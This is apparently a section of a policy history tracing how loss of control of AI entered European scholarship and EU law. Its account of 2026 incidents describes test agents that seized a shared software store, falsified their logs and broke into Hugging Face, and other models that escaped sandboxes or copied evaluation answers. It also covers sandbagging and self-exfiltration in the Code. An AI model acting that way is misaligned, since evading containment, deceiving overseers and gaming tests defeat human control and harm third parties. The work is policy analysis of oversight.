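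The Leuven letter appeared nine days after the date on the pause letter and concerned a harm that had already happened. Coeckelbergh had set similar priorities in *AI Ethics* (2020), where he gave superintelligence a chapter, treated it largely as a story with roots in *Frankenstein* and religion, and then moved on to problems such as privacy and bias. Manipulation also matters for loss of control, because a system that can talk a lonely user into something might also talk an operator out of switching it off. The Leuven group could have made that connection but had an urgent reason to write about the user.

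LAION, a non-profit in Hamburg that publishes open data for training AI, responded to the pause letter with its own petition on 29 March. It opposed a slowdown and asked governments to build a public supercomputer with about 100,000 specialised chips, on which independent researchers could train large models and study their safety. CLAIRE had been asking for a "CERN for AI", named after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, since 2018. Both proposals addressed the high training costs that TAILOR's researchers had noted, but they would also have added another developer of large models to the race that the letter was meant to interrupt.

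In June 2023, dozens of Dutch scientists, former politicians and artists called for human control of AI. De Volkskrant's *Wie bang is voor AI en 'help' roept* includes a letter about the call from Marc Salomon, a professor of decision sciences at the University of Amsterdam. At an international conference, he had asked doctoral students writing about the sensible use of AI for their views. Most slightly preferred the EU's approach to regulation over the British and American one, and almost none feared that AI could lead to very dangerous things. Salomon wrote that he saw this differently. This is an anecdote, but it concerns the generation whose training the EU's research calls had funded.

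### Who treats loss of control as a priority?

Häggström and Metzinger discussed the risks of superintelligence long before 2023, so neither is an example of a change after that year. Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg is a more interesting case. He specialises in automated machine learning, or software that designs and tunes other AI systems, which was also the subject of one of TAILOR's work packages. In May 2024, just before a government summit on AI in Seoul, he and 24 co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in Science.

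Bengio, Hinton, Hutter and their colleagues argue there that companies are trying to build systems that act on their own, that nobody knows how to reliably give such systems the goals people intend, and that people might be unable to control systems that pursue other goals. At worst, they write, humanity could go extinct. They estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications deal with safety, so they ask large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

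A third of the €1.5 billion that the Commission planned to spend on AI by 2020 would have been €500 million, about 40 times TAILOR's budget. But "safety and ethical use" is broad enough that much of TAILOR's work would count towards it, and a funder could probably meet the target with work on fairness and explainability alone. European scholars of present harms therefore had something to gain from a paper about extreme risks.

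Hutter was apparently the only author with a post at an EU university, though Philip Torr and several others worked at Oxford. Hutter's co-authorship is much better evidence of his views than a signature, because the paper makes an argument at length. It shows what he was willing to defend in 2024, but he may have thought the same in 2019 and had no occasion to write it down.

### Who places it among other risks?

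Michele Loi changed his emphasis more than his conclusion between his 2019 criticism of the HLEG's draft and his 2025 paper for AlgorithmWatch. In the later paper, he accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but puts accountability first.

Hagendorff is the clearest example of a European ethicist who changed his subject. His paper *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) compared 22 sets of ethical guidelines and found that accountability, privacy and fairness appeared in about 80 per cent of them. In 2024, by then at the University of Stuttgart, he reviewed the literature on the ethics of generative AI and sorted 378 issues into 19 topics. The topics included safety and alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend) as well as fairness and privacy.

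In the same year Hagendorff published an experiment, *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024). The method comes from psychological tests of whether a child understands that another person can hold a false belief. In a typical scenario, a burglar looking for a valuable object asks the model which of two rooms it is in. GPT-4 gave the deceptive answer in 99.16 per cent of the simple tests. In harder tests, where the other person already expects a lie, it succeeded 71.46 per cent of the time when asked to reason step by step.

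These results show what a model can do but reveal little about what it tends to do, since most people would also lie to a burglar. But Hagendorff's stated reason for the study was the suspicion that future models might deceive their operators and evade monitoring. That suspicion is part of the loss-of-control argument, and he could now test it on a model that anyone could pay to use, which did not exist in 2020. His move is therefore a good reason to doubt that scholars had to abandon a conviction before they took up the subject, since some may simply have lacked anything to study.

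### Who still doubts it?

Floridi still draws the distinction between acting and understanding that he based his doubts on in 2016. He described AI as agency without intelligence in papers from 2023 and 2025, and in a 2024 paper he compared the excitement about it to earlier technology bubbles. But he has made agency central to his account, so he has less reason than before to find it implausible that a machine could escape human control.

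LeCun has spent most of his career in the United States, but he left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company headquartered in Paris. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an article for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. They said that evolution gave people such drives because they had to survive and compete, and that engineers have no need to build them into machines. Pinker had made a similar argument at the European Parliament's workshop, and Häggström's reply to him, that almost any goal may give a system a reason to keep running, applies here too.

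LeCun had not softened his position by 2025. That October, more than 1,000 people called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The same article reports that LeCun had recently called Dario Amodei of Anthropic "intellectually dishonest" for warning about AGI while building it, and that LeCun considers large language models a technological dead end. Amodei's conduct doesn't affect whether the danger exists. If LeCun is right about language models, the danger would probably come later, from some other kind of system, and his own company is trying to build one.

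### New people and new groups

Since 2023, several European institutions have given researchers a permanent place to work on AI safety. The table also includes two groups that predate 2023, to show that not all of this work resulted from the pause letter.

| Group | Place | Began | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florian Tramèr's security and privacy group | ETH Zurich | 2022 | Attacks on AI systems, including agents |
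| Alignment of Complex Systems | Charles University, Prague | 2022 | How AI systems and people affect one another at large scale |
| Jonas Geiping's group on safe and efficient learning | ELLIS Institute and Max Planck Institute, Tübingen | 2023 | How models fail, and how to monitor them |
| Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) | Paris, a non-profit | 2024 | Policy, teaching and technical evaluation |
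| Maksym Andriushchenko's group on AI safety and alignment | ELLIS Institute and Max Planck Institute, Tübingen | 2025 | The behaviour of AI agents |

These are examples, not a complete list. Two of them belong to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which opened in 2023 with €100 million from a private foundation. The founding statement of ELLIS contained little about safety of any kind, so the institute's hiring of two safety group leaders is a change. But the hires reflect the priorities of one well-funded centre, not necessarily the opinions of researchers in the network's 41 units.

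Andriushchenko's career illustrates how someone could reach the subject without debating superintelligence. As a doctoral student at EPFL in Lausanne, he did standard trustworthy-AI research, making image classifiers robust to small disturbances and helping to build a public ranking of the best defences. In 2024 he and others published AgentHarm, a set of 110 harmful multi-step tasks, such as fraud. They tested whether agents would refuse the tasks, and whether agents that an attacker had tricked into cooperating could still do them competently. Although the systems had changed from classifiers to agents, a robustness researcher's habit of looking for the worst case was still useful. However, AgentHarm covers misuse by people who intend harm, not the unintended harm of loss of control.

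The Prague group made a more distinctive contribution. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), its leader Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any machine escaping or rebelling. Companies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. If AI systems took over those roles one by one, that dependence would shrink and so would people's influence, even if every system followed its instructions. An off switch would be hard to use against this process, because each replacement would look like a sensible decision. European scholars of law and democracy could easily take up the argument, since it is about institutions and doesn't need a superintelligence. Its weak point is the assumption that people would not use their remaining political power to stop the process.

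CeSIA has worked mostly in public. In September 2025, it joined The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in leading an appeal for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI, according to Journal du Net's *Un appel mondial pour définir des limites communes à l'intelligence artificielle*. Six years earlier, Metzinger and Bergmann had failed to keep the term "red lines" in the HLEG's Guidelines. The signatories described the lines as a minimum on which governments could agree, and listed dangers including pandemics, mass disinformation, unemployment and human rights violations. A longtime scholar of discrimination could support most of that list without changing her view of AGI.

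### How Europeans interpreted the break-in at Hugging Face

Until 2026, a European sceptic could say that no AI system had ever escaped from its makers in any serious way. That summer's incidents made this much harder to say. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk wrote the fullest independent account of the largest incident in a report for METR and the American safety laboratory Redwood Research. The Hungarian article *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* ("The judge who wasn't even there", Qubit, 2026) retells it roughly as follows.

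OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own closed environment and had to find a flaw and send back a secret string as proof. But 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were faulty and could not be solved as set. The agents had been rewarded only for success and trained never to give up. In May, a stuck agent found that all the environments used the same internal store of software. It left a question there, and other agents answered. By the end of June the agents had administrator rights over the store. A security alarm went off on 27 June, but the engineers on duty saw that the traffic came from the tests and let the tests continue. The agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days and falsified their own logs, and 688 of them attacked Hugging Face.

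According to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, the agents had worked out how to generate the right answers but expected an examiner to read their records and mark them down for cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face to find out how the examiner worked. There was no examiner, and their answers would have received full marks. Some agents ended their own runs to give the others information, and a minority refused to take part, calling the attack unethical. People discovered this only after more than two months, largely by accident.

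Both publications hold people responsible. Qubit concludes that the cause was design errors and overzealous algorithms that shared a delusion, not a machine conspiracy. The Social Europe essayist defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals. The essayist argues that the agents lacked this capacity because everything they did served a task that humans had set, so accountability should stay with the people who define the goals and limits.

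That conclusion about accountability is sound, and a European lawyer would probably welcome it. But it doesn't make loss of control less worrying. The agents pursued an assigned goal, foresaw that someone might penalise their methods, and hid the evidence. The complaints agent that falsified its records did much the same, again pursuing only a goal its managers had given it. The essay's own test of agency is also a little awkward for its argument. The test is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests, and some of the agents did refuse. The essayist could answer that those values came from training too, but people get many of their values from their upbringing.

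The break-in still falls well short of what Bostrom described. The agents weren't superintelligent, they were pursuing only a good mark, and their makers regained control. A loss of control that lasts weeks and ends with repairs resembles a serious industrial accident. The break-in is useful evidence because it shows in detail how the safeguards failed, especially how engineers noticed an alarm and explained it away.

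### The October 2026 letter

On Tuesday 13 October 2026, scientists published an open letter about these incidents. Reports give different totals because signatures accumulated quickly. Boursorama's *IA* gives 225 researchers from 21 countries, KultureGeek's *IA : 406 scientifiques réclament un organisme international de contrôle* gives 406 from 34 countries, and dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives 463. By 19 October the list had 499 names, according to InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026).

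The signatories were responding to incidents at several companies, which InfoCom lists. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. Two of those companies learned of it only when Anthropic told them. A Meta model had entered an outside company's systems after a similar mistake in testing. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, bypassed its test environment's restrictions and copied the answers to an evaluation from the internet.

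The scientists, as quoted by dpa-AFX, recommended that organisations building or testing AI with hacking abilities adopt strong containment at once and "initially default to air gapping", which means cutting the system off from outside networks. They also recommended that governments and experts set up an international body to write standards for safer ways of connecting such systems. Organisations should report containment failures to this body, which would eventually publish them.

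An air gap would have stopped the last step at Hugging Face but not the earlier ones. The agents first found each other through a store of software inside OpenAI's own network, which they would have found just as easily without an internet connection. KultureGeek notes that permanent isolation would also rule out many legitimate uses, and that companies gain commercially from connecting agents to the internet, so each has a reason to loosen its containment before its rivals do. This incentive is the best argument for a common rule. The article also points out that the letter sets no deadline, format or exceptions for publishing incidents, although publishing technical details early could help attackers.

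Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a British-born computer scientist at Berkeley, are the most prominent signatories. KultureGeek also mentions researchers connected with Inria, France's national institute for computer science, and with ETH Zurich. Specialists in computer security and distributed systems, who seldom write about superintelligence, signed too. The signatories committed to three recommendations: better containment, more alignment research and public reporting. None of these concerns extinction, so the signatures don't show what anyone thinks about it.

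LeCun didn't sign the scientists' call. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report, adds that he has argued that the recent incidents reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. Marchandon's French version, *Plus de 400 scientifiques appellent à la création d'un organisme international*, also pairs these two facts. Neither gives the argument as his reason for not signing. It would be an odd reason, because the signatories themselves called the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, and said that stronger procedures could have prevented them. He might have objected to the international body or to the call for more alignment research, but that is a guess.

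Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, also spoke out against "alarmist" talk, according to *Deux « parrains de l'IA » et plus de 400 scientifiques*. In 2024 he had told the New York Times that he didn't believe in AGI, so he too seems to have kept his position after the incidents. Mistral sells AI models and would have to comply with any standards the new body wrote.

The disagreement is now partly about which remedy the incidents call for. KultureGeek argues that a badly built test environment would call for a technical audit, while unpredictable models would justify outside supervision and limits before release. Both descriptions seem to fit Hugging Face, where engineers left a shared store open and ignored an alarm, and the agents used the opening in a way nobody had planned for. Someone who cares only about the engineers' mistakes could still accept all three recommendations,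 just as an aviation engineer wants every crash investigated, whether the cause was a loose bolt or a pilot's decision.

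## How did loss of control enter EU law and public research contracts?

Loss of control entered EU law between 2023 and 2025, mainly through international declarations and AI safety specialists. European research on trustworthy AI contributed little. A recital of the 2024 AI Act mentions the problem in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 defines it and sets out how makers of the most capable models should assess it. The Commission has since hired outside specialists, several of them American, to help it judge those models.

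### From a speech to a recital

On 13 September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen read the extinction-risk statement to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). She attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts, and spoke of a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide AI. Six years earlier, the Commission had told Parliament that it didn't want to discuss speculative issues.

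Her remedies were more familiar. She said the first priority was human-centric, transparent and responsible AI, and she presented the AI Act as the way to get it. She also wanted an international panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the climate science panel. In the same passage she promised start-ups access to European supercomputers to train their own models. She didn't explain how a law built on declared purposes would reduce the risk of extinction.

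Lawmakers had started on the problem before she spoke. In April 2023, twelve members of the Parliament who were working on the Act replied to the pause letter with their own letter. They found parts of the pause letter alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and promised rules for very powerful AI. In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on the largest models with codes of conduct, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral. Negotiators reached a compromise in December. Smuha (2025) introduces the final text in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, and attributes the new rules more to the rapid spread of generative AI after ChatGPT than to any argument about superintelligence.

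The final Act refers to control where it explains systemic risk. In the text published as the European Commission's *Recital 110*, lawmakers wrote that "international approaches" had identified several risks that need attention. The wording of two of them comes almost unchanged from earlier documents:

| Date | Document | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Voluntary commitments by seven AI companies at the White House | Testing whether models can copy themselves or "self-replicate" |
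| October 2023 | Code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process | Models that copy themselves or train other models |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, signed in England by 28 countries and the EU | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| June 2024 | Recital 110 of the AI Act | Both of the last two, nearly word for word |

These phrases reached the Act through Washington, the G7 and a British summit. EU officials took part in the last two, so they didn't simply copy foreign wording. But there is no sign in this chain of the HLEG or the research networks that followed it.

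A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own. The worst event this one describes is a chain reaction that seriously harms a whole city, community or field of activity, which is far less severe than the extinction mentioned in von der Leyen's quotation. The same sentence of the recital also covers discrimination, disinformation and privacy, so lawmakers evidently saw no need to choose between present harms and loss of control.

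### Which companies have duties?

The Act's systemic-risk rules apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 111*). Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train it.

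A common estimate of training computation for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D the number of word fragments in its training text. With 15 trillion fragments, a model with 70 billion values needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and stays below the line. One with 400 billion needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ and exceeds it. GPT-3, the model that had no place in the Commission's 2021 proposal, took roughly 3 × 10²³, so it would fall about 30 times short.

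A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. But the amount of computation is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes less reliable as training gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety rules assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them, but warned that hundreds of models might soon cross the threshold. Their warning appears in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter.

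Providers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The duties apply whether a company sells the model alone or inside another product, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*. The main change from the 2021 approach is that the final Act requires the maker of a model to assess dangers that come from its general abilities, even if nobody has declared a purpose for it. Under the Council's draft of November 2021, a small firm that turned a language model into a recruitment tool would have had to meet all the obligations itself.

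### What a company has to do about loss of control

The Act leaves the method of assessment largely open. Thirteen independent experts therefore drafted a Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show its compliance with the Act in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

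That chapter defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes, including misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-improvement, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification. This description would cover an agent that falsifies records to stop its managers from rewriting its goal, as well as the self-improving AGI from the HLEG's 2018 draft.

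The glossary also covers two possibilities that ordinary product tests leave out. "Deception" includes a model that detects a test and deliberately does badly in it. "Insider threats" include a model that copies itself out of secure storage, so a company's security staff have to treat the model itself as a possible threat.

For a new model, a company that has signed proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It puts loss of control on its list of systemic risks. It can't leave this one out.
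2. It writes scenarios of how people might lose control of the model.
3. It gathers evidence from research, past incidents and forecasts, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of harm.
4. It defines tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and forecasts when its models will reach the next.
5. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. If it isn't, the company must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.
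6. Before the model goes on the market, the company sends a report justifying its decision to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It then keeps monitoring the model, gives outside evaluators access, and reports serious incidents.

The safety margin is important because tests can mislead. Suppose a company tests whether its model can copy itself to an outside computer, and sets its limit at a 10 per cent success rate. The model succeeds in 2 of 50 attempts, or 4 per cent. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12 per cent, which is over the limit. It could be higher still if the model recognised the test and held back. The Future of Life Institute wanted the margin to allow for tests that don't reveal everything a model can do, and for safeguards that a person or the model might get around.

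The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, and says companies should take current trends into account. A lack of data, which in 2019 had been a reason to leave AGI in a footnote, became a reason to look further ahead.

The report to the AI Office closely resembles a nuclear safety case, except that the company itself decides whether to release the model. It sets its own tiers and judges its own model. The AI Office may object, but the company doesn't have to wait for its approval.

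### Who wrote the safety chapter?

Nine of the thirteen experts led the three working groups responsible for safety and security. Most of these nine came from AI safety or from policy on the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. His vice-chairs were Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center in Berlin, a lead writer of the first *International AI Safety Report*, and Nitarshan Rajkumar of Cambridge, who had helped set up the British government's AI safety institute. Markus Anderljung, a Swede at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had written about regulating the most capable models.

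Fewer of the academics had other backgrounds. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna, who chaired the group on risk assessment, was apparently the only one of the nine with a post at an EU university. He had worked on machine learning in medicine and on how researchers measure AI progress. One of his vice-chairs, Marta Ziosi, an Italian at Oxford, had studied bias in a predictive policing tool, a typical subject for European AI ethics. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament then at Stanford, chaired the group on governance and was known for her work on technology and democracy.

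Nuria Oliver, the chair with the strongest links to the European research networks, worked on a different chapter. She co-founded ELLIS and directs its unit in Alicante, and she co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright with Alexander Peukert, a Frankfurt copyright lawyer. The Commission chose the chairs from applicants, so the list may reflect who volunteered as much as whom the Commission preferred.

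### The contracts

The AI Office also needed people who could check what companies reported. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for this work in a tender titled *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. It divided the contract into six lots: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, "sociotechnical" risks, and software for testing AI agents.

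Contractors for each of the five risk lots were to hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could occur and where to set thresholds. They would also build new tests, adapt public ones, write a standard procedure for assessing risk, and brief officials regularly on new models and incidents. The new tests would be private to the Commission, which is sensible because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. The score would then be a poor guide to how the model behaves elsewhere.

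The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that the tender was worth €9,080,000 in total. The lot on loss of control was worth €1.8 million, the same as the lot on CBRN risks and slightly less than the €2 million lot on cyberattacks, according to the forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. That is a fifth of the tender and less than a sixth of what the EU gave TAILOR. The CBRN work runs for three years, according to SecureBio (2026), one of the contractors. If the work on loss of control runs for as long, its budget is €600,000 a year, enough for a handful of specialists.

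The Commission awarded contracts in late 2025 to METR and the American testing company EquiStamp. The Irish Times column *‘You should freak out’* reports that both will help officials spot signs of models evading human oversight, and that Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI trends, will support the work on loss of control. The Commission chose Technopolis Group, a consultancy with long experience of evaluating European research policy, for the work on sociotechnical risks, as the firm announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*.

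METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, and it investigated the Hugging Face break-in after OpenAI's researchers asked it to. Ideally, a regulator's advisers wouldn't need the goodwill of the companies it regulates. But few groups know how to test for loss of control, and those that do have mostly learned by working on these companies' models. European universities could have offered an alternative if more of them had developed that expertise earlier.

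The Digital Europe Programme funded the contracts, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. That programme pays for putting digital technology to use, while Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, pays for research. The contracts buy help with enforcement, whereas the TAILOR grant funded doctoral students and let a network of universities set its own questions. The contracts are therefore not evidence that the Commission now asks academic researchers to study loss of control.

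### Is the existing law enough?

According to the European Commission, the rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them for new models a year later. It has to wait until August 2027 to enforce them for models already on sale. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

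On 25 August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that the EU considers loss of control one of the most serious security risks. She wouldn't say she was afraid of it, and pointed to the AI Act's requirement that providers assess risks continuously (Cakirtekin, 2026).

In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that people who build AI strongly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Officials in Brussels stayed calm, according to Digi24, a Romanian outlet relaying a Politico report. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the EU had already legislated for this scenario. A Commission spokesman pointed to the existing legal framework. Brando Benifei, an Italian member who had helped negotiate the AI Act, wanted Europe to enforce it fully. The head of the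 Italian AI company Domyn called the warning ridiculous, but also a huge opportunity for von der Leyen to explain why the Act exists.

Virkkunen went further in October, telling Reuters that the Act was enough to manage the risk from uncontrolled AI systems, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. The same article reports that signatories of the scientists' open letter that month considered voluntary commitments inadequate.

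The officials can fairly claim that the EU had rules on loss of control before the incidents of 2026, but not that they foresaw the problem when they proposed the Act, because lawmakers added those rules after ChatGPT came out. It is also unclear whether the Act would cover the next such incident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a company's own tests, and the Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the EU market. A recital exempts models used for purely internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that breaking into another company's servers does affect people's rights, but only after the break-in. A laboratory that keeps its most capable model for its own research might therefore have no duties under the Act until something goes wrong.

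Staffing is another weakness, and the drafters complained about it in 2025. They wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall, and said officials were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow frontier AI development. In 2026 Virkkunen told the Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In July the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised for the enforcement team and estimated that the office would have about 40 openings during 2027, subject to the budget. Even if all 40 new hires joined the safety unit, it would still be about 20 short of the 100 the drafters wanted.

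### Do the new rules neglect rights?

The experts' third draft of the Code, from March 2025, made the assessment of many risks to fundamental rights optional. Several politicians who had negotiated the AI Act, including Benifei, protested the change to Virkkunen, and the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders withdrew from the drafting process.

The final text restores some of this. Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights when they list possible systemic risks, and the text gives discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression as examples. But only four risks require assessment in every case: CBRN attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company that concludes that its model's bias isn't a systemic risk doesn't have to assess it further. Companies must also set measurable tiers for these four risks, but they may use other criteria for the rest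 if tiers aren't suitable.

This is better evidence for the distraction claim than survey experiments can provide, because the drafters actually ranked the risks and put rights second. But the Code does not represent the whole law. Its safety chapter was meant for 5 to 15 companies, while most of the AI Act still concerns uses such as recruitment, credit and policing. Smuha describes the Act as a product-safety law "at heart". She notes that some people find it too burdensome and others find it "woefully insufficient" against AI's many risks, and she thinks both have valid concerns.

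### Did law follow scholarship?

EU law on loss of control drew mostly on scholarship that the EU had not funded. The causes of loss of control listed in the Code, such as power-seeking and resistance to goal modification, come from a line of research that Omohundro and Bostrom began. That research reached Brussels after companies, other governments and the Code's drafters had adopted its vocabulary.

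Loss of control also entered EU law before specialists agreed on what the term means. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, published four months after the Code by the British safety organisation Apollo Research, complained that policymakers had to act without a shared and usable understanding of the term. It proposed a classification of its own. Officials need such a classification to decide whether a company's tiers are adequate, so the law created a demand that researchers are now trying to meet.

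Europeans who work on trustworthy AI have a practical reason to take part. The Code's overall aim is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, as the text is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, so the 2019 formula now officially covers loss of control. In its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the Dutch organisation ALLAI listed loss of control among four risks that need particular attention. Virginia Dignum, who founded ALLAI with two other members of the HLEG, had reportedly threatened to leave the HLEG six years earlier if long-term concerns stayed in its Guidelines. ALLAI was describing the Code's contents, so its analysis doesn't show that she has changed her mind, but anyone who advises on the Code now has to deal with loss of control.
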